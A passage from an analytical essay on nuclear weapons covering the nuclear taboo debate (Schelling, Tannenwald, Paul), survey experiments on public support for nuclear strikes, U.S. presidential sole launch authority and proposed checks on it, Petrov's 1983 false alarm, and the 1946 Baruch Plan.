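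Thomas Schelling, whose work on focal points was discussed earlier, thought of non-use as a convention. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, his 2005 Nobel lecture, he said that nuclear weapons are unique largely because people perceive them that way. Each year without nuclear war adds to the tradition that a violator would destroy. Schelling did not think anyone knew whether the convention could recover from a violation. Another nuclear attack might renew the horror of Hiroshima, or the weapons might prove so useful on the battlefield that armies came to treat them as ordinary.

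T. V. Paul, another political scientist, accepts much of Tannenwald's history but rejects the term "taboo". In *Taboo or tradition?*, Paul (2010) points out that a taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states plan for using their weapons and have considered using them in several crises. He prefers the term "tradition". In his view, leaders deter themselves because the weapons' effects are so terrible that a state that used one would lose its reputation, but they could change their minds under enough pressure. *Containing the Atom* partly answers his point about war plans by describing how officials such as Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department under Truman, threatened nuclear retaliation while setting a very high barrier to actual use.

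A single leader could hold back for all of these reasons, so the accounts are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. They differ more on what would follow a violation. If non-use is mainly a convention, one successful and unpunished strike could end it. If officials believe that nuclear use is wrong in itself, that belief could survive a violation, much as the norm against murder survives murders. If leaders hold back mainly to protect their reputations, the norm's survival would depend on whether other governments punished the user.

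Tannenwald credits peace movements and the diplomacy of states without nuclear weapons for the norm against using them, and notes that it grew despite steady official resistance from the United States. No legislature or conference created it. The people who pressed for the norm clearly deserved a say, since they were the most likely targets and could not retaliate.

### Why the line falls at "nuclear"

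The norm depends on whether a weapon is nuclear, not on how much suffering or destruction it causes. American bombers had burned much of Tokyo with conventional weapons months before Hiroshima. By about 1960, Schelling says, engineers could build a nuclear weapon with less explosive power than the largest conventional bomb. Some military planners thought such "little" weapons should escape the stigma, but it still applied to them.

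The rule "no nuclear weapons" needs no measurement, and a nuclear explosion is very hard to hide or to mistake for anything else. If the rule instead allowed any bomb weaker than 1,000 tons of TNT, two armies would have to agree on that number rather than 500 or 5,000. A general hit by what seemed to be 1,200 tons would have to guess whether the enemy had miscalculated or was escalating, and there would be no obvious place to stop afterwards. The line against any nuclear use is also common knowledge. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* describes it as a mutually understood stopping point, which may keep a war limited. The students in Magdeburg cooperated for a similar reason when they knew exactly where disaster began.

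Schelling found other limits of this kind. Armies did not use even small amounts of gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese raids came from North Korea. Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. This made no military sense, but it kept both sides within a limit they could recognise.

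People have rejected nuclear explosions even when the explosions themselves would have killed nobody. In the 1970s, engineers proposed generating electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, and Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss the idea without argument. In 1965, Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, briefed State Department planners on imaginary weapons for Vietnam, including one that would use a nuclear explosion inside the United States to hurl a conventional payload at the enemy. According to Tannenwald, the planners opposed it as much as any other nuclear weapon.

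The norm against using nuclear weapons can make every other method of warfare look acceptable. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. The coalition also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and large numbers of civilians later died of disease and lack of medical care. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo helps shield such methods from scrutiny.

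### What leaders said when the enemy had no bomb

The Korean War began in June 1950, and by the end of November Chinese troops had joined the fighting and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. President Truman let slip at a press conference that the use of atomic weapons was under active consideration. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to plead against using them, and the House of Commons felt that Britain had a right to be heard because it had helped develop the bomb.

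American officials gave many reasons for not using nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that the stockpile was too small to use in Asia, that Korea had few good targets, and that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. A State Department official warned that world opinion would react quite differently to an atomic attack than to a conventional one, even if the military results were the same. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Because people often present themselves favorably in memoirs, his account is weaker evidence than the memoranda, which show both practical and political worries.

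The best evidence for the taboo comes from two men who wanted it gone. When President Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the United States had many more bombs and the Korean War had reached a stalemate. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that they should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. Eisenhower agreed in March that they somehow had to destroy the "tabu". At the same meeting, Dulles conceded that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb." Both men resented this constraint and were speaking in secret to colleagues they were trying to persuade, so neither had any reason to invent it.

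But the constraint might not have held. In May 1953 the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. The Chinese accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and gained time, which seems about right, though the rest was luck. Schelling's convention explains this period less well, because there was hardly a tradition to protect yet. He could not recall American leaders worrying much in 1950 about setting a precedent, and Tannenwald found only scant evidence of such worry under Eisenhower.

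A norm against using nuclear weapons existed by September 1964, when President Johnson declared that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and spoke of 19 "peril-filled" years in which no nation had used the atom against another. His officials treated the question as closed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in November 1964 that he could not imagine a case in which the administration would consider using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. A 1967 memorandum listed seven ways to speed up the war and called the nuclear option "virtually unthinkable". When the military began a secret study of nuclear options to relieve the besieged base at Khe Sanh in 1968, officials in Washington stopped it because they feared a leak.

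Deterrence did play some part in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply counted for very little, but officials did worry that escalation would bring China into the war. They also worried about appearances. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, warned Johnson that the United States would face the charge of using nuclear weapons "against non-whites only". McNamara insisted in 1997 that foreign opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons, and that using them was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Tannenwald finds it hard to believe that foreign opinion played no part, given how much public opinion shaped the rest of the war.

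President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger and a few aides drew up a plan called Duck Hook for a massive assault on North Vietnam, and a still more secret study covered the use of tactical nuclear weapons against the railways from China. Nixon cancelled the operation after huge protests that October. He wrote that a nuclear attack or the bombing of the dikes would have caused an uproar that damaged American policy everywhere. Paul's explanation seems to account for almost all of Nixon's restraint.

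In the Gulf War, Iraq had chemical weapons and the world's fourth-largest conventional army. President George H. W. Bush had decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even after a devastating chemical attack, which Schelling supposed in his lecture would have created a strong temptation to use nuclear weapons. Bush's government took care to keep Iraq uncertain about how it would respond. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defence secretary that "we're not going to let that genie loose." John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that."

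Although these remarks sound like a taboo in the full sense, the coalition was winning easily without nuclear weapons. Powell also writes in his memoir that a study of a nuclear strike on Iraqi troops unnerved him, because destroying a single dispersed division would have taken a considerable number of warheads. Tannenwald replies that treating nuclear weapons as a last resort presupposes a stigma. That is fair, but we still have no case in which the weapons looked decisive and the need was desperate.

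Other countries have also refrained from using nuclear weapons, but their cases do not settle why. Schelling (2005), in a newspaper version of his lecture, noted that Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, did not authorise the use of nuclear weapons in 1973 against Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez Canal, far from any civilians. Historians have far better records of American deliberations than of Israeli or Soviet ones. Also, most of the nuclear powers that lost wars were not fighting for survival. Defeat in Vietnam or Afghanistan was humiliating, but it did not threaten the survival of the United States or the Soviet Union, and the norm may still fail in a war that does threaten a nuclear power's survival.

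### What Americans would approve

Surveys can test whether the public shares the taboo. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building nuclear weapons at a remote site in Syria. The president could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, and respondents read different estimates of each option's chance of success. When both had a 90 percent chance, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45 percent chance, about half did.

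In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) then gave respondents a modern version of Truman's choice. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can order a march on Tehran that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read that it would kill two million.

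| Imagined situation | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Syria, both weapons 90 percent likely to work | About 19% |
| Syria, nuclear 90 percent and conventional 45 percent likely to work | About 51% |
| Iran, 100,000 civilians killed | About 56% |
| Iran, two million civilians killed | About 48% |

When the survey asked whether people would approve if the president had already ordered the strike, the number of deaths made little difference. Approval was about 60 percent at 100,000 deaths and almost the same at two million, Sagan told an audience at Harvard (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). Another group read about a conventional bombing raid that would also kill 100,000 people, and about two-thirds preferred it to the ground war. A smaller share, 56 percent, preferred the nuclear strike with the same death toll, which suggests some special aversion to nuclear weapons, though not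 much.

Press and colleagues found that opponents of the Syrian strike mainly feared it would set a precedent that would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This reason matches Schelling's argument and has little to do with moral revulsion.

Critics have raised several objections to these experiments. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented scenarios lack real political stakes, and built their own experiment around Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons in the 2016 campaign. *Washington Monthly* pointed out that the fictional Joint Chiefs offered no opinion on bombing Iran, whereas generals and diplomats would probably speak out in a real crisis. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran a version of the Iran scenario in 2020 and found that most Americans still said it was wrong to target civilians, and that raising questions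 of law and ethics reduced support for doing so. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes the surveys as an impressive, if contested, body of evidence but considers the theory behind them flawed.

Other surveys have found similar results. Paul cites a 2002 poll in which six in ten Americans found a nuclear response acceptable if Saddam Hussein used chemical or biological weapons on American troops. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino tested similar scenarios in Britain, France and Israel in 2022 and found that support there also depended on how well the weapons would work. Russians seem more reluctant than these results might suggest. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco (2023) found that Russians approved much less of nuclear strikes than of conventional ones in an imagined war with NATO.

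The newest work, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), examines why answers vary so much. It draws on online experiments that began in 2019, all using variations of the Iran scenario, and compares respondents by politics, sex and inclination to punish. It finds no general human attitude to nuclear war. It also examines psychic numbing, people's tendency to feel little more about a million deaths than about a thousand, which would help explain the flat approval figures for Mashhad.

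### Can officials keep a taboo that voters don't share?

The surveys weaken Tannenwald's account, though less than they first appear to. She argues that the taboo restrains leaders in three ways, through domestic opinion, world opinion and personal conviction. If most voters would back a strike that saved soldiers, a president has less to fear at home than Nixon thought. But Nixon gave way to protesters, who were never a majority. Respondents' private preferences are also a poor guide to a norm, which depends on what people expect of one another. A voter may approve of bombing Mashhad and still expect allies to be appalled.

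Officials probably think differently from survey respondents. Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War war games and reported in 2018 that the American officials and officers in the leading roles were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They may have been reluctant as much because they were uncertain how the enemy would respond as for moral reasons. Experience with these questions seems to matter, and in the United States the president's experience matters most because only the president can order a launch.

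The clear line makes a violation easy to identify, but much of the enforcement would have to come from other governments. American planners have long expected them to react. Schwartz (2024) quotes an early Cold War forecast that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that many more people elsewhere, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt its justice. An American president who needs bases and allies has to take those doubts seriously, while a leader who has already lost most foreign goodwill has less reason to.

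*How Durable Is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* compares the norm with an older one against bombing cities and concludes that it is much more fragile than most analysts think. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities at the start of the Second World War, but within a year they were doing it, and by 1945 hardly anyone in command objected. The comparison is imperfect because bombers often hit cities by accident, which made it harder to tell whether the norm had been broken than it would be after a nuclear explosion.

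### Threats and doctrines since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has tested the norm harder than any event since the Cold War. President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert days after the invasion began in February 2022. That September, as his army retreated, he promised to use "all the means" available to defend Russian territory and said he was not bluffing. American officials privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons, and the G20 countries, including Russia, declared both "inadmissible". William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that the concerns raised by Xi and by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, were having an effect on the Russians. Deterrence and concern for reputation both discouraged Russia from using nuclear weapons, so we cannot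 tell from the outcome which mattered more.

In November 2024 Russia loosened its published nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus, and treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. Ukrainian troops were then holding part of Russia's Kursk region, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers that belonged to Russia's nuclear forces. Both events arguably met the doctrine's conditions, but Russia responded to each with conventional weapons. Written doctrine, like Eisenhower's speeches, seems to be a poor guide to whether a state will use nuclear weapons.

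Also in June 2025, the United States attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain. The situation closely resembled the one in the Syrian survey question, since a nuclear weapon would have been more likely to destroy the target. The Air Force used 30,000-pound conventional bombs instead.

Several nuclear powers, not only Russia, had loosened their doctrines on nuclear use before the war in Ukraine. Paul warned in 2010 that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had extended the circumstances in which they might use nuclear weapons to include pre-emptive strikes and action against terrorists or "rogue" states. Other supports for the norm have weakened since. Schelling thought the best argument for the treaty banning nuclear tests was symbolic, because nearly 200 ratifications would strengthen the convention against use. The American Senate had rejected that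 treaty in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and in October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered new tests. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

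## Who may order a nuclear launch in the United States

Only the president can order American forces to use nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. This power, called sole authority, covers a first strike as well as retaliation. Its legal basis is fairly thin. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, calls the power inherent in the president's role as commander in chief, while Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, attributes it largely to policy tradition. According to the official record, President Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision, but that "history had given him this power."

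### How the president came to decide alone

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a way to stop the atomic bombing of Japan. President Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted it, and the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it. Groves later described Truman's part as "noninterference." On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote back that nobody was to use it on Japan "without express authority from the President." Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

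The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bombs from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members the president appointed. The armed forces could have weapons only if the president told the commission to deliver them. Truman later announced that, by law, only the president could authorise the use of the bomb. But Knight-Boyle points out that the act only let him decide when to hand weapons over and did not require his approval for each use. Custody mattered because early bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off.

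During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, James Forrestal, the defence secretary, wanted the military to take custody of the atomic bombs so that it would be ready for an atomic war. Truman told Forrestal he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. He heard both sides at a meeting on 21 July and kept the bombs in civilian hands. He told the meeting that the atomic bomb wiped out women, children and unarmed people, and so was not a military weapon.

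Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked for a high-level decision on whether the United States intended to use atomic weapons in a war, according to a history excerpted by CrimeReads. The National Security Council replied in September 1948 with *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, usually called NSC-30, which left the question open. NSC-30 argued that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war, and that Soviet leaders might attack if they heard that Americans were even debating the matter. It also expressed concern about putting a "moral question" to the American people too early, and said that if the public was to decide, it should do so in an actual emergency. It told the military to plan for atomic war and left the decision to the "Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required." Officials have treated that sentence as the foundation of the president's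 sole authority ever since, although the paper was mainly an attempt to put off a decision.

Truman would not share the power with allies. When British Prime Minister Clement Attlee visited Washington in 1950, he asked for a written promise of consultation and got only a statement that Truman wished to keep him informed. Eisenhower agreed in 1958 to procedures for reaching a joint decision with Britain, but these depended on "circumstances at the time".

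For much of the Cold War, the president was not the only person who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower shared this authority with his commanders, who held most of the stockpile by the end of the 1950s. In 1956 he gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against enemy bombers, and in 1959 he let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him. McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy in 1961 that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could therefore "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised those orders in 1968, and the last known advance permission ended in 1992.

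Locks helped presidents take that authority back. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft guarded by very few Americans. A weapon with such a lock cannot be armed without the right code. Other weapons got locks over the following decades, but the Navy did not finish installing a comparable system for its submarine missiles until 1997. Officers could also defeat the purpose of a lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said, and the Air Force denies, that Strategic Air Command kept the unlock codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would slow a launch.

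### From the order to the launch

Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, distinguishes between emergencies in which the military wakes the president and those in which the president wakes the military. Planners built the system with the first kind in mind.

If satellites and radars detect missiles heading for the United States, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. His advisers assess the attack and explain the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president picks a plan and proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon then sends the launch crews a short coded message identifying the plan. The crews check the message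 against codes in their safes, and in a Minuteman launch centre two officers turn their keys together.

Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that time. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, because detecting the attack and carrying out the mechanical steps of a launch would take up the rest of the time.

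A president who wants to strike first has no such deadline but can use the same procedure. He may ask for advice beforehand but is not required to.

| Who | Part in a launch | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary | Advises | No veto |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Advises and helps confirm that the order is genuine | No veto, and not in the chain of command |
| Head of Strategic Command | Advises and carries out the order | Must refuse an illegal order, but the president can replace him |
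| Launch crews | Check the codes and fire | Can refuse, but other crews can still launch |
| Vice president and cabinet | None | Can declare the president unable to serve, if they have time |
| Congress | None | No veto |

Refusals by missile crews would probably not prevent a launch. Five Minuteman crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and votes from any two crews are enough to fire them, so at least four crews would have to refuse to stop a launch. If each crew independently had an even chance of refusing, the missiles would still launch about 81 percent of the time. Real crews, who know that the codes match but not why the president gave the order, are much less likely to refuse.

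### What the codes cannot confirm

The codes show that an order comes from the person who holds the office. At noon on inauguration day, the outgoing president's codes stop working and the new president's start. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the 1981 attempt on his life, but both men remained president throughout. The system relies on officers who share something like Hart's rule of recognition and can apply it in minutes to an order that might kill millions.

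In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training for a Minuteman crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had flown rescue missions in Vietnam and was not refusing to serve. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him, reasoning that a launch officer did not need to know. Its position had some logic, because an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate if every crew first had to confirm that the president was sane. But nobody told Hering that someone higher in the chain of command would make that check.

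The following summer, as Congress considered impeaching President Nixon, he told reporters that he could pick up the telephone and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead. *How to Limit Presidential Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, repeats a report that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told the Joint Chiefs to route any emergency order from Nixon through Schlesinger himself. In another version, commanders could check with either Schlesinger or Henry Kissinger. The law professor Jack Goldsmith writes in Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* that the historical record remains contested. If Schlesinger did give the instruction, it could have worked only if each officer expected the others to wait for his word, because the launch procedure gave him no veto.

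General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did something similar on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that he gathered the officers who would handle a launch order, told them to involve him, and asked each one to confirm that they understood. In a memorandum to Congress that September, Milley said that he was part of the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command", and that his job was to help authenticate an order and make sure the president was fully informed. By that account, he could insist on discussing an order with the president, but the president didn't need his agreement. People who find this reassuring might object if a general did the same to a president they trusted.

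In November 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held what *Senate Examines Launch Authority* (Reif, 2017) calls the first congressional hearing on launch authority since 1976. According to The Cipher Brief, Senator Chris Murphy said he and others feared President Trump might order a strike "wildly out of step" with the national interest. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, answered that officers must refuse illegal orders. Under the laws of war, a nuclear strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and avoid disproportionate harm. Kehler said that if he doubted an order's legality, he would tell the president he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he didn't know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, added that a president could replace a commander or defence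 secretary who balked.

Feaver was more reassuring. He said in testimony reported by The Washington Times (2017) that a president who wanted to launch an unprompted strike would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow him down. That seems right, but those people have trained to act fast, and military lawyers review the prepared plans in advance, so an order to carry one out would look lawful. The Congressional Research Service says that legal doubts are more likely to lead to changes in an order than to a refusal. Goldsmith expects even less resistance under Trump, whose lawyers appear to have accepted the White House's version of the facts when they approved strikes on boats it linked to drug cartels.

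### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known case of an officer using his own judgement comes from the Soviet Union. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning post near Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that Americans starting a nuclear war would send more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

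Less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Petrov kept a false report from reaching leaders who would have had only minutes to act on it. Unlike the computers, he could consider whether the warning made sense as the start of a war. He had no power to launch anything, and he did not disobey a launch order. His superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so we can't be sure that he prevented a war.

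Petrov's judgement was also a gamble, since he later said he had thought the odds were about even. If the missiles had been real, he would have used up most of his government's time to respond. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers reasoned this way could have deliberately started an attack with only five missiles. A government also can't count on having someone like Petrov on every shift. He believed that his colleagues, who had only military training, would have reported an attack. The United States and China declared in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But human control doesn't ensure that anyone exercises judgement, since a launch crew that only matches codes is also made up of humans.

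### Does anyone have the right to decide alone?

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had handed choices about their own survival to a small group of officials and experts without ever really deciding to. He called rule by those who supposedly know best "guardianship", an idea that goes back to Plato. Dahl took the case for it seriously, because most voters know little about missiles or warning systems, but he argued that guardians would need good moral judgement and the will to act on it as well as technical knowledge. Technical knowledge is not enough to decide how many foreign civilians a country may kill to save its own soldiers, or how much risk of annihilation it should accept to protect an ally. He distinguished delegating a decision, as patients do with surgeons they can dismiss, from giving up control for good. He also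 suggested having randomly chosen citizens study such issues at length and advise the government.

A president isn't a guardian in Dahl's sense, because voters choose presidents, and seldom for their knowledge of nuclear strategy. In an emergency, though, a president picks from plans that specialists wrote long before. *A Sobering Duty*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that presidents have mostly reacted with horror to the plans they inherited. Their reaction suggests that an elected amateur adds something. Dahl's criticism applies even better to NSC-30, because its drafters wanted to keep the moral question from the public until there was no time to discuss it. But his remedy might not produce more restraint if voters are readier than officials to use the bomb, as the Iran survey and the Cold War games suggest.

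In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that the Constitution deliberately makes it difficult to go to war. Congress has to declare war, and then many citizens have to be willing to fight it, so each of them has a chance to refuse. She reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as spreading military power among the people for this reason. A nuclear launch bypasses both kinds of consent, because one person can kill millions with the help of very few others. Scarry concludes that this arrangement is a monarchy, incompatible with constitutional government, and that the weapons themselves must be eliminated.

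Her reading of the Second Amendment is unusual, and the Supreme Court held in 2008 that the amendment protects an individual right to own a gun for self-defence. Her point about Congress is harder to answer. Congress has not declared war since 1942, but ignoring a rule for decades doesn't show that the rule was wrong. McKeon, who is no abolitionist, told the 2017 hearing that a president may repel a sudden attack or pre-empt an imminent one, but does not have "carte blanche to take the country to war" (Maine Public's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Examines President's Ability To Order A Nuclear Strike* (2017)). If he is right, the legal case for sole authority is strong for retaliation but weak for an unprovoked first strike, though nobody has the power to enforce that distinction.

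The case for sole authority is strongest for retaliation. A committee might not be able to meet and agree in ten minutes, and an enemy who expected it to fail would have more reason to attack. Recognising one person as the decision-maker also prevents conflicting orders, and Raz thought this sort of coordination could justify authority. But speed is less essential than this suggests, because American submarines might survive an attack and bombers can leave their bases early. A president could therefore wait to find out whether a warning was real.

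When no attack is imminent, there is time to consult, so the argument for letting the president alone order a launch has to rest on deterrence. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and its threat to do so on behalf of an ally such as South Korea might be less credible if Congress had to vote. That is a drawback, although allies already depend on one person they did not elect, and the people who would be bombed have no say in any version of the system.

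### Requiring someone else to agree

Feaver described the basic difficulty to the senators as the "always/never dilemma", according to The President and the Bomb's *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017). Nuclear weapons must always work when properly ordered and never go off otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that requiring an extra official's consent would block half of all reckless orders but also, through hesitation or a dead telephone line, 5 percent of justified ones. Two such officials, judging independently, would block 75 percent of reckless orders and almost 10 percent of justified ones. Officials who owed their jobs to the president would not judge independently, however. If the requirement covered only first strikes, it would not impede retaliation.

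A bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would bar spending on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. According to Congress Docket's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), the bill counts any strike as first use unless there is confirmation of a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. Read strictly, that might rule out a launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. A public vote in Congress would also warn the enemy, which might then strike first.

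In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person* (2026), Representative Scott Peters makes a more modest proposal. The defence secretary would have to certify a first-strike order as valid and legal, except for launches on warning of an attack. The defence secretary is usually easy to reach, but the president picks the secretary and can fire one who says no. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested in 2018 adding the attorney general, whom the president also picks and can fire. The Union of Concerned Scientists has proposed the vice president and the Speaker of the House instead. The president can't dismiss either of them, but giving a member of Congress a say in a military command might well be unconstitutional.

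Kehler warned the senators that "when we come up with fixes, we create other problems." A president could also ignore a new law. But officers could recognise an order that lacked a required vote or signature much more easily than one that was disproportionate under the laws of war, and each would know that the others could recognise it too. In Basu's account, this is how statutes work. A law requiring consent would have answered at least part of Hering's question.

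Congress's objections carry far less weight once fighting has started. In June 2026 both chambers voted to direct Trump to end hostilities with Iran, the first time they had done so under the War Powers Act of 1973 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). The House passed another such resolution in July by 214 votes to 208, after twelve straight nights of American strikes. It did not have the force of law because such resolutions never go to the president for signature (Greene, 2026, *The Republicans Who Have Voted to Limit Trump’s Iran War Powers*).

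In a 2023 poll cited by Knight-Boyle, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch. In mid-2026, the Markey–Lieu bill was in committee in both chambers. Both it and the Peters bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. Either bill would also need the signature of the president, whose power it would limit, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

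## The Baruch Plan and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946, while Congress was deciding who in the United States should control the atomic bomb, the new United Nations was discussing whether any country should have it. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to an international body on certain conditions, but the offer failed within the year. Two decades later, most governments settled for a weaker arrangement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets five states keep their bombs and requires the others to accept inspections.

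### A plan to own the dangerous plants

The American offer began with five consultants to the State Department, including David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. They worked under a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, so their plan is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that a ban policed only by inspectors would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would struggle to tell an honest programme from a dishonest one until a late stage. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, and the consultants doubted that able scientists would take such dreary work. Inspection would also leave national rivalry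 in place, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking all dangerous nuclear work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material, while governments and companies could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. Inspectors would not have to judge intentions, because anyone else running an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose. The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants on their own soil to fall back on.

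President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), left mining and refining largely to private industry. He also added penalties for violations, about which the consultants had said little. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he called for an international law "with teeth in it". The United Nations Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto enforcement, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke its promise not to build bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a counterproposal.

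| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that can make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage left to negotiation | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Mostly left open | Swift, with no veto | Each state punishes its own violators, and the veto stays |

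### Who goes first

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a survey of its uranium while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have abandoned the process halfway, having given up very little. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would instead have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

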